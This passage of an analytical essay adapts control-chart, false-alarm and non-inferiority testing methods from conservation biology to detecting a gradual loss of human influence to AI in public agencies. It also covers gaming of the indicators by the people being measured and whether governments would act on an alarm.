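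Waiting also has benefits. *Choosing optimal trigger points for ex situ, in toto conservation* analyses when to move the last wild population of a threatened species into captivity. With each year of delay, managers learn more about how fast the population is falling, and protection in the wild has another chance to work, but the population may shrink further. The same trade-off applies to any remedy that is hard to undo, such as taking AI out of a service that relies on it.

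If the damage compounds, long delays deserve extra weight. Halme and Koivunen describe H. Vincent Poor's result that, when the harm from a delay grows exponentially, the best chart is a CUSUM with a small constant added at every update. For a target step of one σ and harm that grows by 5 percent per observation, this lowers the allowance k from 0.5 to 0.45. The threshold has to rise to keep the same ARL0, so detection is slightly slower on average, but very long delays are less common.

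### A budget for false alarms

A government worried about human influence would monitor much more than one agency. With 20 independent indicators, each giving one false alarm in 20 years, it would get one false alarm a year on average. If a real decline begins in one of them every ten years, only about one alarm in eleven would be real, even if the charts catch every decline.

To bring the total back to one false alarm in 20 years, each indicator needs an ARL0 of 400 years, or 1,600 quarters. By the cube-root law, this lengthens the delay in detecting the agency's decline only from 12 quarters to 14 with independent noise, and about two thirds of alarms are then real. But no one can check a 400-year false-alarm rate against a short record, because that rate depends on how often extreme values occur and on the baseline staying constant for centuries.

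Related indicators also tend to give false alarms at the same time. If a model update makes errors harder to spot everywhere, ten charts may signal in the same quarter. The average is still one false alarm a year, but ten simultaneous alarms look like strong confirmation of a general decline. An analyst who knows that the indicators share a source of noise should give their agreement much less weight.

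Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that no method with a finite ARL0 can guarantee a limit on the share of alarms that are false at every moment a user might choose to stop, although limiting the share seems more natural than limiting the number. If nothing has changed and the user stops at the first alarm, every reported change is false, however long the wait was.

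They propose *error over patience*, which divides the error rate by the expected monitoring time. A government that plans to monitor for ten years (40 quarters) and accepts an expected 20 percent share of false reports would set the limit at 0.2/40, or 0.005 per quarter. This implies an ARL0 of at least 200 quarters for the whole system.

One of their methods runs an e-detector on each indicator and lowers the threshold when several have strong evidence. With 20 indicators and this limit, a single indicator counts as changed only if its e-detector reaches 4,000, while five together need only 800 each. For a drift, the lower threshold shortens the delay by only about 7 percent, so the method's main benefit is its guarantee about which indicators it reports.

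### A tolerated path instead of a baseline

All of this assumes that the indicator should stay level, but many indicators of AI's role should not, because people expect and often want AI use to grow. A chart that used this year's AI use as its baseline would soon signal a change, and would signal again after every restart. Sharma and colleagues found that the signs of disempowerment they measured were already rising, so those series have no stable period to use as a baseline.

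Someone therefore has to specify a *tolerated path*, the level allowed for the indicator in each future year, and the chart monitors deviations from that path. Suppose the ministry expects the AI's errors to become subtler and tolerates a fall in the catch rate of half a point a year. If the rate actually falls by a full point a year, only half of that fall counts as a deviation, and at φ = 0.6 the trend test needs 46 quarters to detect it instead of 29. By then the officials catch 68.5 percent of the errors. Tolerating the half-point fall delays detection by more than four years, far more than any choice between good detectors would.

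Statistics can't determine which path of decline to test for. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that judging a loss of influence involves deciding which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. Officials might tolerate a low detection rate that claimants would not.

Setting separate paths for AI use and human influence avoids some of the trouble. The ministry could let AI draft every decision, provided that officials still catch at least 75 percent of planted errors. Growing use alone would then set off no alarms, and the chart would track the influence that people want to preserve.

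Whoever sets the path can also redraw it after every alarm, which would hide a decline just as a continually updated baseline does. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a mathematical model of a person who takes advice from an AI, avoids this by fixing the reference at the start. It compares what the person can now expect to achieve, judged by their original goals, with what they could have achieved at the start without the adviser. The model leaves out advice that changes the person's goals. A whole society's goals will change, sometimes for good reasons, so its path will need revision. If the path were revised only on set dates, and its distance from the original were still published, people could at least see each time the standard was lowered.

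### Indicators that people learn to beat

Once a department's budget or a company's contract depends on an indicator, people have a reason to improve the number without improving what it measures. Officials may learn to recognise planted errors, or managers may put their most careful reviewers on the drafts they expect the auditor to use. If this adds half a point a year to the measured rate, the test again takes 46 quarters to signal, by which time the true catch rate has fallen by 11.5 points. If it adds a full point a year, the measured rate stays flat while the officials' attention keeps falling.

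Limits on AI reduce the value people get from it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the incentive to get around those limits to grow with the value lost.

The auditor can make gaming harder by changing the type of error without notice and by comparing the results with real errors that claimants later report. Records kept for other purposes also help. Bollinger and colleagues suggest procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings as signs that an institution is drifting. They rate these as easy to obtain but only moderately informative. They also argue that the monitors should be independent of AI developers, and call lasting funding from outside the industry the most valuable single reform.

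### When the responders weaken too

In most uses of control charts, the fault does not affect the person who responds to it. An engineer can repair a filling machine however badly it fills bottles. A loss of human influence is different because the people who would have to respond are the ones losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this loss may "subvert our traditional mechanisms for course-correction".

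They add that a remedy could make the problem worse. If a government taxed AI profits and distributed the money, people would keep their incomes but depend on the state for them, and so have less leverage to change its policies.

The response time in the timing condition therefore grows while the auditor waits. Suppose it starts at four years and lengthens by 10 percent for every point the catch rate has lost, because fewer officials remember how to do the work. The design with half the noise, which was fast enough when the response always took four years, gives its alarm after 4.6 years. By then the response takes 5.8 years, so the total is 10.4 years, just over the ten-year limit.

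*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates institutions that keep moving staff and money from prevention to the latest crisis until they can no longer rebuild what they have lost. They reach that point within 15 to 20 years, and formal ways to contest AI decisions delay it only to between 25 and 35 years. These dates are speculative because they depend on how fast institutions lose capacity, which no one has measured. The more useful point is that a procedure for contesting decisions needs experts and funding, so it may fail when people need it most.

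One answer is to agree on the response while institutions are still strong. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) proposes separate sets of US policies for unemployment of about 5 percent, about 10 percent and above historical peaks. Because the existing triggers for extending unemployment benefits "can fire late and unevenly", it suggests making extensions automatic. It also recommends starting some measures before any disruption is visible, such as investment accounts for citizens, which need years to grow.

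The proposal has limits as a model for protecting influence. Unemployment can stay low while people lose their say over decisions, and according to the framework, the quality of jobs may erode before their number does. The framework also covers only AI capabilities that exist now or that Anthropic expects within about a year, because the company can't forecast further with confidence. A trend test that takes seven years would therefore have to follow officials through several generations of AI, each with different kinds of error.

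### Reversing the burden of proof

An ordinary trend test assumes that nothing has changed until the data show otherwise. With poor data it usually detects no trend, and people easily take that as good news. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* calls this reading a fundamental misinterpretation.

*Non-inferiority testing* starts from the opposite presumption. The analyst first chooses a margin, the largest acceptable decline, and presumes that the true decline is at least that large until the data rule it out. A non-inferiority test is one half of an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is too small to matter in either direction. *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* explains that such tests require the analyst to set the smallest important effect in advance.

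Suppose the agency may keep using AI only if it passes a review after five years, and the margin is a decline of 1 point a year. At φ = 0.6, the fitted slope has a standard error of about 0.62 points a year. An ordinary one-sided test at the 5 percent level finds a decline if the fitted slope is below −1.02. The non-inferiority test lets the agency pass only if the slope is above +0.02. The table gives the chance that the review leads to restrictions on AI:

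| True state of the agency | Ordinary test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|
| No decline, noise of 2 points | 5% | 51% |
| Decline of 1 point a year, noise of 2 points | 49% | 95% |
| No decline, noise of 1 point | 5% | 6% |
| Decline of 1 point a year, noise of 1 point | 94% | 95% |

With noisy data, the ordinary test misses half of the real declines, which harms claimants. The non-inferiority test catches nearly all of them but also leads to restrictions on AI in half of the agencies where nothing is wrong, which harms those agencies and their AI suppliers. Halving the noise removes most of the harm under either test. An agency that prefers to be left alone benefits from noise under the ordinary test, but has a reason to pay for more precise measurements under the non-inferiority test.

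Conservation law already uses both presumptions. According to *Managing the effects of multiple stressors on wildlife populations in their ecosystems*, endangered populations may require action until their extinction risk is acceptably low, while for other protected species, evidence of a decline may trigger it. As with the looser tests for whales, the reversed burden of proof fits best where the loss would be hard to undo but the protective action would not.

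One good objection to the rule is that passing the test may require more data than anyone has. *Global monitoring for biodiversity* warns that ruling out even catastrophic declines can take a large number of monitored populations. If every use of AI had to pass such a test, many harmless and valuable uses would fail for years. The rule also strengthens the incentive to produce favorable data, so whoever needs to pass the test should pay for the measurements but not make them.

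The margin is hard to justify as well. *Observations on Neotricula aperta*, a study of a freshwater snail that carries a parasite, tested for the absence of a population trend. The researchers would normally have based the margin on data for the same or a similar species, but none existed, so they used simulations. There is also no comparable case to provide data for setting a margin on the loss of human influence.

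Losses within the margin can also add up. With very precise data, an agency that loses 0.9 points a year would pass every five-year review and be down 18 points after 20 years. A second limit, such as no more than 5 points below the original 80 percent, would prevent this.

### Would anyone act on the alarm?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that statistics are not the main obstacle, because people often ignore the warnings they already have. Conservation offers strong evidence for this. *Counting the books while the library burns* (Lindenmayer, Piggott and Wintle, 2013) collects cases in which researchers monitored threatened species until the species went locally, regionally or globally extinct. More precise counts would have documented these losses better but would not have prevented them.

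The sceptic is clearly right about some measures of AI's role, such as its growing share of research at AI companies. That change is obvious without any test, and the hard part is deciding what to do. *A Unified Conceptual Framework for Gravitational Instabilities* (2026), a paper on landslides and similar collapses, likewise describes turning observations into operational decisions as a central challenge for early warning.

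Lindenmayer and colleagues argue that a monitoring programme should state in advance how its findings will trigger action. *A road map for designing and implementing a biological monitoring program* gives the example of a manager who burns, grazes or mows a grassland once woody plants cover a set share of it. According to the road map, this approach suits cases where the effect of the response is already well known. No one yet knows which measures would restore human influence, so early alarms should probably trigger trials of several remedies instead of one fixed response.

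Preparing its response in advance saves the agency slightly more time than halving the noise in its data. If preparation lets it respond in one year instead of four, detection and response together take 8.2 years with the original noisy data. Without preparation, they take 8.6 years with half the noise, which quadruples the information from each reading.

Better detection and greater willingness to act also multiply each other's effect. Suppose the five-year review uses the ordinary test and the government acts on only 20 percent of true alarms. With noisy data, a real decline leads to action about 10 percent of the time. Halving the noise alone raises this to 19 percent, and acting on 60 percent of true alarms alone raises it to 29 percent. Doing both raises it to 57 percent.

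Monitoring may also make people more willing to act. Mongabay's *Conservation collects more data than ever. What is it for?* (2026) reports on researchers who list fifteen reasons to monitor nature, including guiding decisions, building public support and securing funding. Regularly publishing how many errors officials catch could give voters and journalists something definite to ask about, years before any chart signals a change. Without those figures, a minister could say that officials still check every decision, and no one could show that the checks had stopped working.
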